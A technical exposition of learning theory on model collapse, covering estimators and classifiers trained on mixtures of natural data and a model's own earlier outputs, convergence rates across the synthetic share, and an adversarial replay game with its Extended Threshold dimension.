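Suppose the true mean is 10, the last estimate is 12 and α is 0.9. Without noise, the new batch would average 11.8. Subtracting 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 leaves 1, and dividing by 0.1 gives 10. This removes the old error, but the division also makes the noise ten times larger, so the variance of Z_t is V/(1 − α)², or 100V.

Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, use this correction to estimate discrete distributions, such as word frequencies, and the same algebra works for any mean. The corrected averages are uncorrelated with one another and with the first batch. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives a combined estimate with variance

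V/(1 + (t − 1)(1 − α)²).

The table compares the methods at α = 0.9, in units of V. The last row is for a learner that can identify the natural examples and averages only those.

| Method | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| More weight on the first batch | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Subtracting the old estimate | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
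| Natural examples only | 0.53 | 0.092 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |

After 10,000 rounds, the correction has about a thirtieth of ERM's variance. Amin and colleagues show that when the plain average is the best unbiased estimate on natural data, no weighting of the batches can make the variance shrink faster than order 1/t. The correction reaches that order for every α below 1. If the noise in the batch averages is Gaussian with constant variance, the correction's variance equals the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest possible for any unbiased estimate based on those averages. This holds whatever estimates the learner released in earlier rounds.

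Writing the method as an update shows where ERM goes wrong:

Y_t = Y_{t−1} + g_t·(X_t − Y_{t−1}), with g_t = (1 − α)/(1 + (t − 1)(1 − α)²).

ERM follows the same rule with g_t = 1/t, the formula's value for α = 0, so it is the right method when all the learner's data are natural. At α = 0.9, ERM moves the estimate halfway to the new batch's average in round 2, when moving it a tenth of the way would be better. By round 10,000, ERM's steps are only a tenth of the better size.

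The correction needs the batches in order and a value for α. A learner that has used it from the start needs only its latest estimate, whereas one that switches from ERM has to look up the estimate used to generate each old batch. The value for α can be approximate. If the true share is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.85 or 0.95, its long-run variance is about a third higher than it could be. Any assumed value below 1 still gives convergence. The method can also handle a generator whose output differs on average from the fitted mean. The learner then samples from the stored model and subtracts the average of those samples, which removes a bias that ERM would keep.

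### What it costs not to know provenance

When the learner knows which examples are natural, a batch of n examples is equivalent to n(1 − α) natural ones, compared with n(1 − α)² when it relies on the correction. At α = 0.9, a batch of 100 is therefore equivalent to ten natural examples with known provenance but only one with the correction, so the correction needs ten times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy.

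Kanabar and Gastpar prove that, up to constant factors, this loss is unavoidable for discrete distributions if the earlier estimates were accurate and the natural share α does not fall too fast. If α is constant, the loss is a constant factor. If α shrinks towards zero, the ratio between the two errors can grow without limit, although both may still go to zero.

The correction also converges in some cases where ERM does not. With equal batches, it needs the sum of (1 − α_t)² over all rounds to be infinite. This holds whenever ERM converges, and also when the natural share falls like 1/√t. In the earlier example of that second case, 19% of the first batch's error is permanent under ERM. Under the correction, the fraction left is 14% after 100,000 rounds and continues to fall, though only like the inverse of a logarithm.

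### Weights for a learner that knows provenance

A learner that keeps all its data and knows which examples its earlier models produced can drop those examples. Weighting becomes useful when the learner has to discard old data and has only the last model's output to replace them. One reason for discarding data, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, is that privacy rules limit how long a company may keep personal data.

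In its setting, each round brings n new natural examples and m synthetic ones from the latest model. The learner gives the natural average a weight w and the synthetic average a weight 1 − w, and then throws both batches away. In the long run the variance S of the estimated mean satisfies

S = w²·Σ/n + (1 − w)²·(S + Σ/m).

With k = n/m, S is smallest at w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2, where it equals w·Σ/n. The next table gives S in units of Σ/n, the variance from one natural batch alone.

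| Synthetic examples per natural one | Best natural weight w | Variance at the best weight | Variance with equal weight per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.50 |

When the number of synthetic examples, m, is large, their average reproduces the old estimate almost exactly. Giving the natural data a small weight w then works like taking a moving average over many past natural batches. Pooling makes w too small for the number of synthetic examples, and the variance of the pooled estimate never falls below half that of an estimate from one natural batch.

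The weight w cannot be too small if the learner also estimates the covariance, because the expected squared error of that estimate grows without bound when w is below about 1/m. Any constant weight also leaves some permanent error at fixed n and m. With enough synthetic data, a weight chosen for the planned number of rounds T reduces the error to order (log T)/T, close to the 1/T of a learner that had kept everything.

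With equal amounts of both kinds of data, the best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The same formula holds in large samples for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* finds the same number for regressions with more parameters than examples, where the learner picks the smallest coefficients that fit the training labels exactly. In this version, the same inputs get fresh natural labels and fresh synthetic labels in each round, and the learner fits a weighted average of the two.

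Any weight on the natural labels between 1/3 and 1 does better there than using natural labels alone, and the best weight cuts the variance by 38%. The bias does not change, because it comes from directions that the inputs never cover. A learner that picks the best weight separately in every round would use 1, 2/3, 5/8, 13/21 and so on, quickly approaching 0.618, and would have the same long-run error as one that uses the best fixed weight. The gain depends on getting new natural labels each round. If the learner keeps reusing its original ones, the best weight on them is 1, and the synthetic labels only add noise.

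Ridge regression needs more care because its penalty shrinks every fit, so the next model trains on labels that are already too small. In the long run, the bias equals that of an ordinary ridge fit with penalty λ/w, which is twice the intended penalty when w = 1/2. In the cases the paper analyses, the best natural weight w is always at least one half, and it approaches 1 as λ grows.

None of this helps unless model-generated data can be separated from the rest. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* suggests watermarks and statistical detectors for this, but Turgeman and Tirer call exact separation unrealistic.

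### Releasing a random classifier on purpose

Kanabar and Gastpar's lower bound on the error gets weaker when the earlier estimates were poor. This suggests that a learner could do better later by releasing something worse now, since output far from the truth is easier to tell apart from natural data. The first of Amin and colleagues' two algorithms for classifiers takes this idea to its limit:

1. In round t, with probability 1/√(n(t + 1)), release a classifier that ignores the point and returns a random label.
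2. Mark the batch collected after each such release.
3. In every other round, run ERM on the marked batches alone and release the result.

In a marked batch, a synthetic label is right half the time at every point. Each label is therefore wrong with probability α/2, which is below one half whenever α is below 1. This is the random noise that Angluin and Laird studied, so ERM finds the true concept. The learner's earlier mistakes don't feed back into the batch because the random classifier contains none of them.

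Amin and colleagues bound the expected error by a term of order √(d·log(nt))/((1 − α)(nt)^(1/4)), plus smaller terms for the random releases. The rate is slow because the algorithm uses few of the examples. With batches of 100, it makes about 20 random releases in 10,000 rounds, so it trains on about 2,000 of the million examples.

At α = 0.9 the marked labels are wrong 45% of the time. For the earlier class of a thousand rules, Angluin and Laird's bound then requires about 212,000 marked examples, and at n = 100 the algorithm needs over 100 million rounds to mark that many. But the bound is pessimistic here, because a rule with error e differs from the true concept on only a share e of the examples, and wrong labels elsewhere add equally to both error counts. Accounting for this reduces the requirement to about 20,000 marked examples, or a million rounds. By this count, the error for a finite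 class falls roughly like t^(−1/2) rather than t^(−1/4).

The random releases also ensure that classifiers rank in the same order on the marked batches as on natural data, even if natural labels are noisy or no classifier in the class is perfect. In a marked batch, the expected loss of any classifier f is (1 − α) times its error on natural data, plus α/2, and the second term is the same for every f. ERM on the marked batches therefore converges to the best classifier in the class. Amin and colleagues list classes with no perfect classifier as an open problem, but their simplest algorithm seems to handle them.

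The method doesn't require knowing α, only which rounds followed a random release. Its drawback is that users occasionally get a model that is wrong half the time. These releases become rarer as t grows, but Amin and colleagues call them "unrealistic and unnatural".

### Learning where the last model is wrong

The second algorithm releases no random classifiers and learns from every round. It uses the fact that the last model cannot have produced a label that differs from its own prediction. In the realizable case, such a label is natural and correct, so the model is wrong at that point. A label that matches the prediction may just repeat the model's error, so it doesn't show whether the model is right.

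The learner therefore has some examples that certainly lie in the region where its model is wrong, but none that certainly lie where it is right. This is the problem of learning from positive and unlabelled examples. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, illustrate it with advertising, where someone who responds to an advertisement is certainly interested, but someone who does not respond may or may not be.

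Liu and colleagues solved the realizable version in 2002. Among the candidate regions that contain all the positive examples, their learner picks the one with the fewest unlabelled points. The positive examples stop the region from being too small, and the unlabelled points stop it from being too large. With VC dimension d, the learner reaches error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given on the order of (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples of each kind. Mansouri and Ben-David note that it does not need to know what share of all points is positive. This matters in the loop because that share is the last model's error rate, which is unknown.

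Amin and colleagues apply the rule in stretches of many rounds, which they call epochs:

1. Release one classifier g and keep it for the whole epoch.
2. Compare each new label with g's prediction, and collect the points where they differ as positive examples.
3. Set aside other points from the epoch, without their labels, as the unlabelled examples.
4. Find the region where g is wrong by Liu and colleagues' rule, using as candidates the sets on which g differs from some classifier in F.
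5. Reverse g's labels inside that region and release the result for the next epoch.

If too few contradictions arrive, the learner keeps g, because their absence is itself evidence that g's error is already below the target.

Suppose points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each classifier is a threshold that labels everything to the left of its cut 1 and everything else 0. The true cut is at 0.50, the current one is at 0.60, and α is 0.9. Of 1,000 new examples, about 100 fall between the two cuts. About 90 of these have the synthetic label 1, and about ten have the natural label 0. Both sources give the same label everywhere else. The current classifier therefore disagrees with about ten labels and the true concept with about 90, so ERM on this batch would choose a cut close to 0.60.

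The second algorithm starts from the ten contradictions. Suppose they lie between 0.509 and 0.593. Each candidate region runs from 0.60 to some other cut and must include all ten. The region with the fewest unlabelled points starts just left of 0.509. Reversing the labels in that region moves the cut to about 0.509, and the error falls from 10% to 0.9%. The 90 wrongly labelled points affect this result only as unlabelled points.

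In the earlier three-point example, a single natural label at the middle point corrects the mistake. With α = 0.95, such a label arrives after about 20 rounds on average.

### How long the epochs must be

As the classifier improves, examples that contradict it become rare. With an error of 0.9%, only nine examples in 10,000 contradict it, so collecting another ten such examples means drawing about 11,000.

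Amin and colleagues halve the target error in each epoch. Reaching a target ε requires about d/ε contradictions, and each example yields one with probability about (1 − α)ε. An epoch therefore takes on the order of d/((1 − α)nε²) rounds, up to logarithms, and the error after t rounds is at most on the order of √(d/((1 − α)nt)). They note that a rate of 1/(nt) is possible if only the final model matters, because the learner can then release poor classifiers in all earlier rounds to get more contradictions. They leave open whether 1/(nt) is possible in every round at once.

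In the threshold example, ten contradictions reduced the error about tenfold, and ten more would do so again, however small the error had become. This suggests that a number of contradictions proportional to d, up to logarithms, should be enough to halve the error, instead of d/ε, because the contradictions are a random sample from the region where g is wrong and the learner only has to find most of that region. Each epoch then takes about d/((1 − α)nε) rounds, and the error falls like d/((1 − α)nt).

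The algorithm as stated requires the value of α to set the length of each epoch. Amin and colleagues suggest estimating α by releasing a classifier that always outputs 0 and then one that always outputs 1, since the share of labels equal to 1 rises by α between the two batches. This again means releasing two useless models. Ending each epoch after a set number of contradictions, rather than a set number of rounds, would probably remove the need for α.

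### When natural labels can be wrong

The second algorithm depends heavily on the realizable case. If natural labels are sometimes wrong, a contradiction no longer proves an error, but the algorithm must still choose a region that contains every contradicted point. A single wrong label can therefore force it to reverse correct predictions across a large region.

Mansouri and Ben-David show that this difficulty is general. When no classifier in the class fits perfectly and the share of positives p is unknown, the best possible guarantee is an error of max(p, 1 − p)/min(p, 1 − p) times that of the best classifier in the class. For a model that is wrong on 5% of points, the factor is 19. If the best classifier has 1% error, the learner is then guaranteed only an error of at most 19%, which is worse than the 5% it started with.

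A learner that knows α can avoid this, because the subtraction that worked for means also works for losses. On a batch whose synthetic labels come from g, the expected loss of a classifier f is

(1 − α)·(error of f on natural data) + α·Pr[f and g disagree].

The learner has both f and g, so it can count how often they disagree on the batch. Subtracting α times the share of examples on which they disagree from f's empirical loss, then dividing by 1 − α, gives an unbiased estimate of f's error on natural data. In the threshold example, the true concept disagrees with 90 labels and with 100 of g's predictions, so its corrected error count is (90 − 0.9 × 100)/0.1 = 0. The current classifier, g, disagrees with 10 labels and never with itself, so its corrected count is 10/0.1 = 100, its actual number of errors.

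Minimising the corrected loss over all rounds should converge for every α below 1 and every class with finite VC dimension, whether or not a perfect classifier exists. It needs neither random releases nor certain labels. However, dividing by 1 − α magnifies the chance variation in each batch. In the realizable case, the assumed value of α can be somewhat wrong, because the true concept still has the lowest expected corrected loss as long as the assumed value is strictly between 2α − 1 and 1. ERM is the special case with an assumed value of zero, which is why it is safe only for α below one half.

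This correction uses a single α, which is wrong in places when the synthetic share is uneven. The second algorithm handles an uneven share better. Mansouri and Ben-David extend Liu and colleagues' rule to positive examples that over-represent some parts of the region. The learner needs more positives as the sample becomes less representative, but it still converges if natural labels keep arriving in every part of the region.

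Computation is a problem for all these classification methods, because finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements, or the region with the fewest unlabelled points, can mean searching the whole class. Amin and colleagues don't account for this computation in their theorems. The learner also needs to know which model supplied the synthetic labels in each batch. If an older model or another company's model contributes some of them, a label that contradicts the latest model may be synthetic and wrong, and subtracting the latest model's share leaves the other models' errors in the data. When an adversary chooses which old outputs re-enter the data, the learner needs a different kind of method, such as a closure algorithm.

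## How long convergence takes

If the learner keeps its data, ERM's estimate of a mean converges at every constant synthetic share α below 1, but only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. Real learners stop much sooner, so how useful the guarantee is to them depends mostly on whether α is below or above one half. Below one half, the synthetic examples multiply the amount of data needed by a constant. Above one half, convergence gets slower as α increases, and at α = 0.99 the estimate after a million rounds is still worse than the one from the first batch.

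### Three rates from one recursion

Let v_t be the variance of the estimate after t equal rounds, in units of V, the noise variance of one batch's average. The recursion for the pooled mean is easier to solve for s_t = t²·v_t, the variance of the sum of all batch averages:

s_t = (1 + α/(t − 1))²·s_{t−1} + 1.

For large t, each round increases s by about 2αs/t + 1. The 1 is the new batch's own noise, and the other term arises because the synthetic part of the batch repeats the pool's current error. Treating t as continuous gives the equation ds/dt = 2αs/t + 1, whose solutions are

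s = t/(1 − 2α) + C·t^(2α) for α ≠ 1/2,

s = t·ln t + C·t for α = 1/2.

The constant C depends on α and on what happens in the early rounds. Dividing by t² and keeping the larger term gives the variance:

| Synthetic share | Variance for large t, in units of V |
|---|---|
| α below 1/2 | 1/((1 − 2α)·t) |
| α = 1/2 | (ln t)/t |
| α above 1/2 | C·t^(−2(1−α)) |

Turgeman and Tirer prove these three rates for the mean in their Gaussian loop, with the pool size N in place of t. Their theorem does not cover the covariance, but it converged at matching rates in their simulations.

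When α is below one half, convergence has the same rate as on natural data but a worse constant. In the long run, an α of 0.25 requires twice as much data, and an α of 0.45 requires ten times as much. The factor approaches ten very slowly because the two terms in s nearly cancel at first. At α = 0.45, it is 4.3 after 100 rounds and 7.7 after a million.

When α is above one half, the exponent itself gets worse. Halving the squared error takes 2^(1/(2(1−α))) times as much data, which is 4 times at α = 0.75, 32 times at α = 0.9 and about 10¹⁵ times at α = 0.99. The next table shows how many rounds of entirely natural data would give the same accuracy as t rounds of the loop.

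| Synthetic share α | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.25 | 53 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.45 | 23 | 1,600 | 130,000 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 980 | 67,000 |
| 0.75 | 3.8 | 35 | 350 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

At α = 0.9, a million rounds give the same accuracy as eight rounds of entirely natural data, even though a tenth of all the data is natural. At α = 0.99, the learner needs about 160 billion rounds to become as accurate as it was after its first batch. The learner at α = 0.99 converges and the one at α = 1 does not, but their accuracy would differ little after any realistic number of rounds.

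### Why the rate changes at one half

The noise in batch k enters the estimate with a weight roughly proportional to k^(−α), so it contributes variance proportional to k^(−2α). For α up to one half, the sum of these contributions grows without limit as more rounds arrive, and any one batch's share tends to zero. For α above one half, the sum is finite, and the early batches permanently keep a fixed share of the variance. At α = 0.9, the first batch accounts for about 54% of the variance in the long run, and the first ten for about 90%.

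Probability theorists knew of this transition long before it was studied in model-made data. In 2004, Schütz and Trimper, in *Elephants can always remember*, studied a walker on a line who remembers every past step. In the version that corresponds to the loop, the walker repeats a randomly chosen earlier step with probability α and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Repeating a random earlier step is equivalent to sampling from a model that has learned the frequencies of left and right steps so far. The walker's position divided by the number of steps is therefore the ERM estimate of a mean whose true value is zero. Schütz and Trimper solved the walk exactly, and Turgeman and Tirer's recursion reduces to theirs when every batch holds a single example.

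According to *Strong limit theorems for step-reinforced random walks* (2023), Jean Bertoin found a similar transition at one half for steps with any finite-variance distribution, not just coin tosses.

Kubota and Takei (2019), in *Gaussian fluctuation for superdiffusive elephant random walks*, describe what happens in a single run, which the variance alone does not show. Up to α = 1/2, the estimate keeps crossing the true value, and its error has a Gaussian distribution in the limit. Above one half, the error is approximately

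W·t^(−(1−α)),

plus Gaussian noise of order 1/√t. W is a random number that differs between runs but settles down within each run, largely during the early rounds. A run that ends up with a positive W eventually stays above the truth and approaches it only from that side.

This makes slow convergence hard to detect from the estimates alone. At α = 0.9, doubling the number of rounds removes only about 7% of the remaining error. Someone who compared the estimates before and after the doubling would find that they almost agree, and might conclude that they were already close to the truth.

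### A missing logarithm

The bound that Amin and colleagues gave in January 2026 differs from these rates at α = 1/2. They state that for every t from 3 onwards, the variance lies between one half and four times

[1/t + 1/t² + t^(−2(1−α))]·V.

At α = 1/2 the variance is close to V·(ln t + 1.02)/t, which exceeds the stated upper limit of (8/t + 4/t²)·V after about 1,080 rounds. No multiple of 1/t can be an upper limit here, because a limit of C/t on v_t corresponds to a limit of C·t on s_t, and the recursion makes s_t grow like t·ln t.

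The constants are also too small on either side of α = 1/2. For α just below 1/2, the stated bound approaches 4/t, while the true variance approaches 1/((1 − 2α)·t). The variance therefore eventually exceeds the bound when α is between 3/8 and 1/2, though this can take many rounds (about 2,200 at α = 0.45). Replacing the 4 with a larger constant would not help, because 1/(1 − 2α) grows without limit as α approaches 1/2. Above 1/2, the factor of four is too small for α up to about 0.66.

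The mistake comes from one step in the proof, where Amin and colleagues bound a sum of terms k^(−2α) by an integral but omit the factor 1/(1 − 2α) when they evaluate it, which is where the logarithm would have appeared. Their exact formula for the variance is correct, as are their rates for every α except one half. Turgeman and Tirer's theorem, published in November, includes the logarithm and lets the constants depend on α.

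In practice the correction is modest. With α = 1/2, the variance after a million rounds is about 15 times that of natural data, whereas the January bound would allow at most eight times. The estimate still converges much faster than at α = 0.75.

### Why more data can make the estimate worse at first

When α is large, the squared error rises before it falls. In round 2, ERM gives the new batch as much weight as the first, so

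v₂ = ((1 + α)/2)² + 1/4.

At α = 0.9, the few natural examples in the new batch remove about 10% of the old variance, but the batch's own noise adds 25%, so the variance rises by 15%. With equal rounds, v₂ is greater than 1, the value after the first batch, when (1 + α)² is greater than 3. The error therefore rises at first if α is above √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

In later rounds, refitting removes about 2(1 − α)·v_t/t of the variance and adds about 1/t². The added noise shrinks faster than the correction, so the variance rises to a single peak and then falls. With equal rounds, it peaks 19% above its starting value in round 4 when α = 0.9, and 53% above it around round 32 when α = 0.99. At α = 0.9, the variance doesn't drop below its starting value until round 24, so a learner with fewer rounds would do better to keep its first estimate.

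The threshold and the height of the peak depend on the relative sizes of the batches. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulation, the first batch was twice as large as the later ones, so the threshold was lower, at about 0.65, and the rises in error, 25% and 62%, were larger. By their recursion, the error peaks when the pool holds 70 examples at α = 0.9 and around 560 at α = 0.99.

If the later batches are very small compared with the first, the threshold falls towards one half, because the first estimate is already accurate and a mostly synthetic batch adds more noise than correction. If the later batches are very large, the threshold approaches 1, because even a small natural share then supplies more natural examples than the first batch did.

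### More rounds or larger batches

The factors of 32 and 10¹⁵ apply to a learner that adds rounds of the same size. If the learner instead doubles the size of every batch, including the first, the squared error after a given number of rounds halves at any α, because V is inversely proportional to the batch size n.

At α = 0.9, a million examples split into 100 rounds of 10,000 therefore give about a fortieth of the variance of a million split into 10,000 rounds of 100. But the learner with larger rounds also starts with 100 times as many examples that are certain to be natural, so this comparison is not a reason to retrain less often.

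With the first batch fixed, frequent retraining is better. Suppose a learner starts with 100 natural examples, and α is 0.9. If all further data arrive in one enormous batch, the first fit generates the whole synthetic part, and about 90% of its error remains in the new estimate. If the same data arrive in many small batches, the model improves as it is retrained, and only about 40% of the first error remains by the time the pool holds a million examples. The small batches add noise, but the total variance is still less than half of what the single batch leaves.

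### What perfect detection would gain

If the learner could recognise every synthetic example, it could delete them all and average the natural ones. Turgeman and Tirer measure how much this would help by comparing the number of natural examples in the pool with the number needed to match the accuracy ERM gets from the whole pool.

When α is below one half, the gain from detection is bounded. A pool of N examples contains about (1 − α)N natural ones, and ERM on the whole pool does as well as it would on (1 − 2α)N natural examples, so the ratio approaches (1 − α)/(1 − 2α). This is 1.5 at α = 0.25 and 5.5 at α = 0.45. The ratio grows like log N when α is one half and like N^(2α−1) when α is above one half, so in these cases detection becomes more valuable as the learner collects more data.

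With a million examples in Turgeman and Tirer's setting, the gain from detecting natural examples reaches a factor of about 1,000 for α between 0.9 and 0.95. At α = 0.9, the pool contains about 100,000 natural examples, but ERM's estimate is about as accurate as an average of 100 natural examples. At α = 0.99 the gain is smaller because there are fewer natural examples to find. In a fully synthetic stream, detection could recover only the first batch, and the gain is at most a factor of two.

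Subtracting the old estimate from each batch achieves part of this gain without detecting which examples came from earlier models. At α = 0.9, it makes the million examples worth about 10,000 natural ones, compared with about 100,000 under perfect detection and about 100 under ERM.

A filter doesn't have to catch every synthetic example. Suppose α is 0.9 and a filter removes 95% of the synthetic examples and none of the natural ones, without favouring high or low values. The synthetic share falls to 0.045/0.145, or about 31%, which is below one half and restores the 1/t rate. In the long run, the filtered data are worth about 55% as much as the natural examples alone. A higher α requires a much better filter. To bring the synthetic share below one half, the filter must remove more than 89% of the synthetic examples at α = 0.9, but about 99% at α = 0.99.

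## What happens when an adversary chooses which old outputs return

The convergence results so far assume that chance determines which examples are synthetic. A filter that misses some kinds of output more often than others breaks this assumption, and so do people who repost only an old model's most striking outputs. In the worst case, an adversary chooses which old outputs come back, and when. No learner is then guaranteed to converge to the truth, because the adversary may send back nothing but old outputs. Theorists therefore set weaker goals, such as making few mistakes on the true labels that arrive. Some learners achieve this, but they have to be careful about what they release.

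### The replay game

Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in an Echo Chamber*, study this problem as a game. They use the word "replay" for the return of a learner's own earlier output as if it were new evidence. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner releases a classifier.
2. The adversary picks a point and shows it with a label. The label is either the true one or one that an earlier release gave to that point.
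3. The learner updates its classifier without knowing where the label came from.

A round counts as a mistake only if the label shown is true and the current classifier got it wrong. The learner never sees the count. The setting is realizable, but the adversary need not fix the true concept f* in advance. It may choose f* at the end, from the classifiers in the class that fit every label that cannot have been a replay. Without replay, this is the standard mistake-bound model of online learning, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988.

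If the adversary shows a point with a label that no earlier release gave it, that label must be true. Under random mixing, Amin and colleagues had to compare a label only with the latest model's prediction, but here it must differ from every earlier release's prediction. Once the learner's releases have given a point both labels, any label shown there later can't reveal which one is true.

A learner can make few mistakes and still have an inaccurate classifier. If the learner starts by predicting 0 everywhere and the adversary replays that prediction forever, the learner makes no counted mistakes and learns nothing.

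### A learner that changes only when it must

A threshold on the points 1 to N with cut k labels points below k as 0 and all other points as 1. For thresholds, Dmitriev and colleagues' conservative learner starts by predicting 0 everywhere. When it sees a label of 1 at a point where it predicts 0, it moves its cut down to that point. It ignores all other labels.

Suppose there are ten points and the true cut is 4.

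| Round | Current cut | Label shown | Where the label can come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 8 is 1 | only the truth | mistake, cut moves to 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 is 0 | the first release | no change |
| 3 | 8 | 5 is 0 | any earlier release | no change |
| 4 | 8 | 5 is 1 | only the truth | mistake, cut moves to 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 is 1 | only the truth | mistake, cut moves to 4 |

The labels in rounds 2 and 3 are false but do no lasting damage. The learner predicts 1 only where the truth is 1, so every false label it can receive is a 0, which it ignores. Its predictions change only from 0 to 1, so a label of 1 that contradicts the current release also contradicts all earlier ones and must be true. Each mistake moves the cut down by at least one point, so the learner makes at most N mistakes, however long the game lasts.

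### Two contradictory predictions

Without replay, binary search is far better. It puts the cut in the middle of the remaining possibilities and makes at most log₂(N + 1) mistakes, but with replay it can keep making mistakes forever.

On the same ten points, binary search starts with a cut at 6. The adversary shows point 6 with label 0, which must be true because there is nothing to replay yet. The true cut is therefore 7, 8, 9 or 10, or there is none, and the learner moves its cut to 9. The learner has now released both labels for point 8, first 1 and then 0, and both are still possible. From round 3 onwards, the adversary shows point 8 in every round with the label the learner does not currently predict. Each of these labels could be a replay, so none rules out a candidate. At the end, the adversary picks a true concept that agrees with the label it showed more often, so at least half of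 those rounds count as mistakes.

Dmitriev and colleagues define the trap region as the set of points where the learner has released both labels and the labels known to be true are compatible with either. They prove that if this region is not empty at any time in the first half of a T-round game, an adversary that can choose the points can force about T/4 mistakes. To avoid this, a learner must keep its first prediction at every point until it has proof that the prediction is wrong.

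This makes the conservative learner nearly optimal. Against any learner that starts at 0 everywhere, the adversary can show labels of 1 at points N, N − 1, N − 2 and so on. At each point the learner either still predicts 0 and makes a mistake, or has switched to 1 before it had proof and created a trap. A different first release can at most halve the number of mistakes, because the adversary can work through either the points that this release labels 0 or those it labels 1, whichever group is larger. The number of mistakes an adaptive adversary can force is therefore of order min(N, T). For 1,000 points, a learner that starts with its cut in the middle and then moves only on proof makes at most 500 mistakes with replay, compared with nine for binary search without it.

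### The Extended Threshold dimension

The same reasoning gives a measure of difficulty for every class F. It treats each classifier as the set of points that it labels 1, and it needs three definitions:

- **Threshold dimension:** the largest k for which there are k points and k + 1 classifiers in the class, numbered from 0 to k, such that classifier i contains exactly the first i points. The class can then imitate thresholds on k points.
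- **Closure:** the class together with all intersections of its members.
- **Representation relative to f:** the class that results when we replace each classifier by the set of points where it differs from a fixed classifier f.

The Extended Threshold dimension of F is the threshold dimension of the closure of F's representation relative to f, for the choice of f that makes this number smallest.

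Here f is the learner's first release. After that, the learner can safely reverse f only where it has proof, so the set of reversed points grows in steps. The threshold dimension of the closure is the largest possible number of steps. For thresholds on N points, the best f cuts in the middle, and the dimension is N/2, rounded up.

Dmitriev and colleagues' closure algorithm applies the conservative strategy to any class. It first releases f. Whenever a label shows that f is wrong at a new point, the algorithm finds all the classifiers in F that disagree with f at that point and at every point reversed so far. It then reverses f wherever all of these classifiers disagree with it. The number of mistakes is at most the Extended Threshold dimension, however long the game lasts, and no learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

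This dimension can be large even when the class is easy to learn without replay. Suppose the class contains every classifier that labels at most one point 1, and every classifier that labels at most one point 0. Without replay, the learner makes at most three mistakes. It predicts 0 everywhere until it sees a 1, then 1 everywhere until it sees a 0, which leaves only two candidates. With replay, switching from all 0 to all 1 puts almost every point in the trap region. The Extended Threshold dimension of this class is at least half the number of points.

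Finding the best first release can be computationally hard. Manurangsi (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of (Extended) Threshold Dimension and (Semi-)Ladder Index*, proves that computing the Extended Threshold dimension is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many problems that have none known. Under a stronger assumption about such problems, no fast algorithm can even approximate it well. Any fixed f still gives a valid bound, though perhaps a much larger one. For classes of VC dimension 1, every f in the class is within a factor of two of the best.

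### Learners restricted to their own class

The closure algorithm may release a classifier outside F. A proper learner, which must always release a member of F, can do much worse. Suppose F is the class of unions of two intervals, and the learner starts by predicting 0 everywhere. The adversary then shows three well-separated points with the true label 1. Two intervals can cover all three only if one of them also covers the gap between two neighbours. The learner has no evidence about that gap, and its first release predicted 0 there, so predicting 1 there creates a trap. The closure algorithm avoids this by predicting 1 only at the three points.

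Dmitriev and colleagues prove that a class has a proper learner with a bounded number of mistakes exactly when, for some f, its representation relative to f is intersection-closed, meaning it contains all intersections of its members. Thresholds in one direction, intervals and axis-aligned rectangles are already intersection-closed. If no such f exists, an adaptive adversary can make every proper learner err in a constant fraction of rounds. Without replay, every finite class has a proper learner that makes finitely many mistakes.

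### Random points with chosen labels

Dmitriev and colleagues also consider an adversary that chooses only the labels, while the points are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. For thresholds, they state that the expected number of mistakes is of order min(N, log T). In their proof of the upper bound, the adversary always shows the true label, and every true label is 1. The conservative learner then errs in round t only if the new point lies below all the earlier ones, which has probability at most 1/t. Over a million rounds, these bounds add up to about 14 expected mistakes.

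But the adversary can cause more mistakes by sometimes replaying old outputs than by always telling the truth, which teaches the learner too quickly. Suppose the points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true cut is at 0 and the learner's cut is at 0.5. The adversary shows the true label only for points at most 0.001 below the learner's cut, and replays the first release's 0 for anything lower. Each true label now means a mistake for the learner but moves its cut by only 0.0005 on average. The learner makes about 1,000 mistakes over a million rounds before its cut gets close to 0.

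In general, this strategy forces on the order of √T mistakes if N is large enough, so the stated upper bound is wrong. The adversary cannot do much better, because the successive cuts form a decreasing subsequence of the random points, and the longest one among T points has length about 2√T. The correct bound for the conservative learner is therefore of order min(N, √T). The learner's mistakes still become rare as T grows, since √T/T tends to zero. The proof of Dmitriev and colleagues' bound of order d·log T for intersection-closed classes of VC dimension d has the same gap. The gap does not affect their logarithmic lower bounds, which also hold for other learners.

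### What carries over to random mixing

The adversary could choose random mixing, so a mistake bound for the replay game also holds for random mixing at every synthetic share α. The impossibility results do not apply to random mixing, because they depend on the adversary's choice of labels. In the binary search example, the adversary contradicts the learner at point 8 in every round. Under random mixing, only the latest model's labels return, so a label that contradicts that model still proves it wrong.

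For intersection-closed classes, random mixing also makes the conservative strategy converge quickly. The learner fits the smallest region in the class that contains every example labelled 1, and ignores all labels of 0. The first fit, to natural data, lies inside the true region, so the synthetic labels of 1 it produces are correct and fall inside the region the learner already has. Only natural labels of 1 can enlarge the region, and they never take it beyond the true one. The same argument applies in every later round. The learner therefore ends up with the same classifier it would have fitted to the natural examples alone, although it cannot tell which examples those are.

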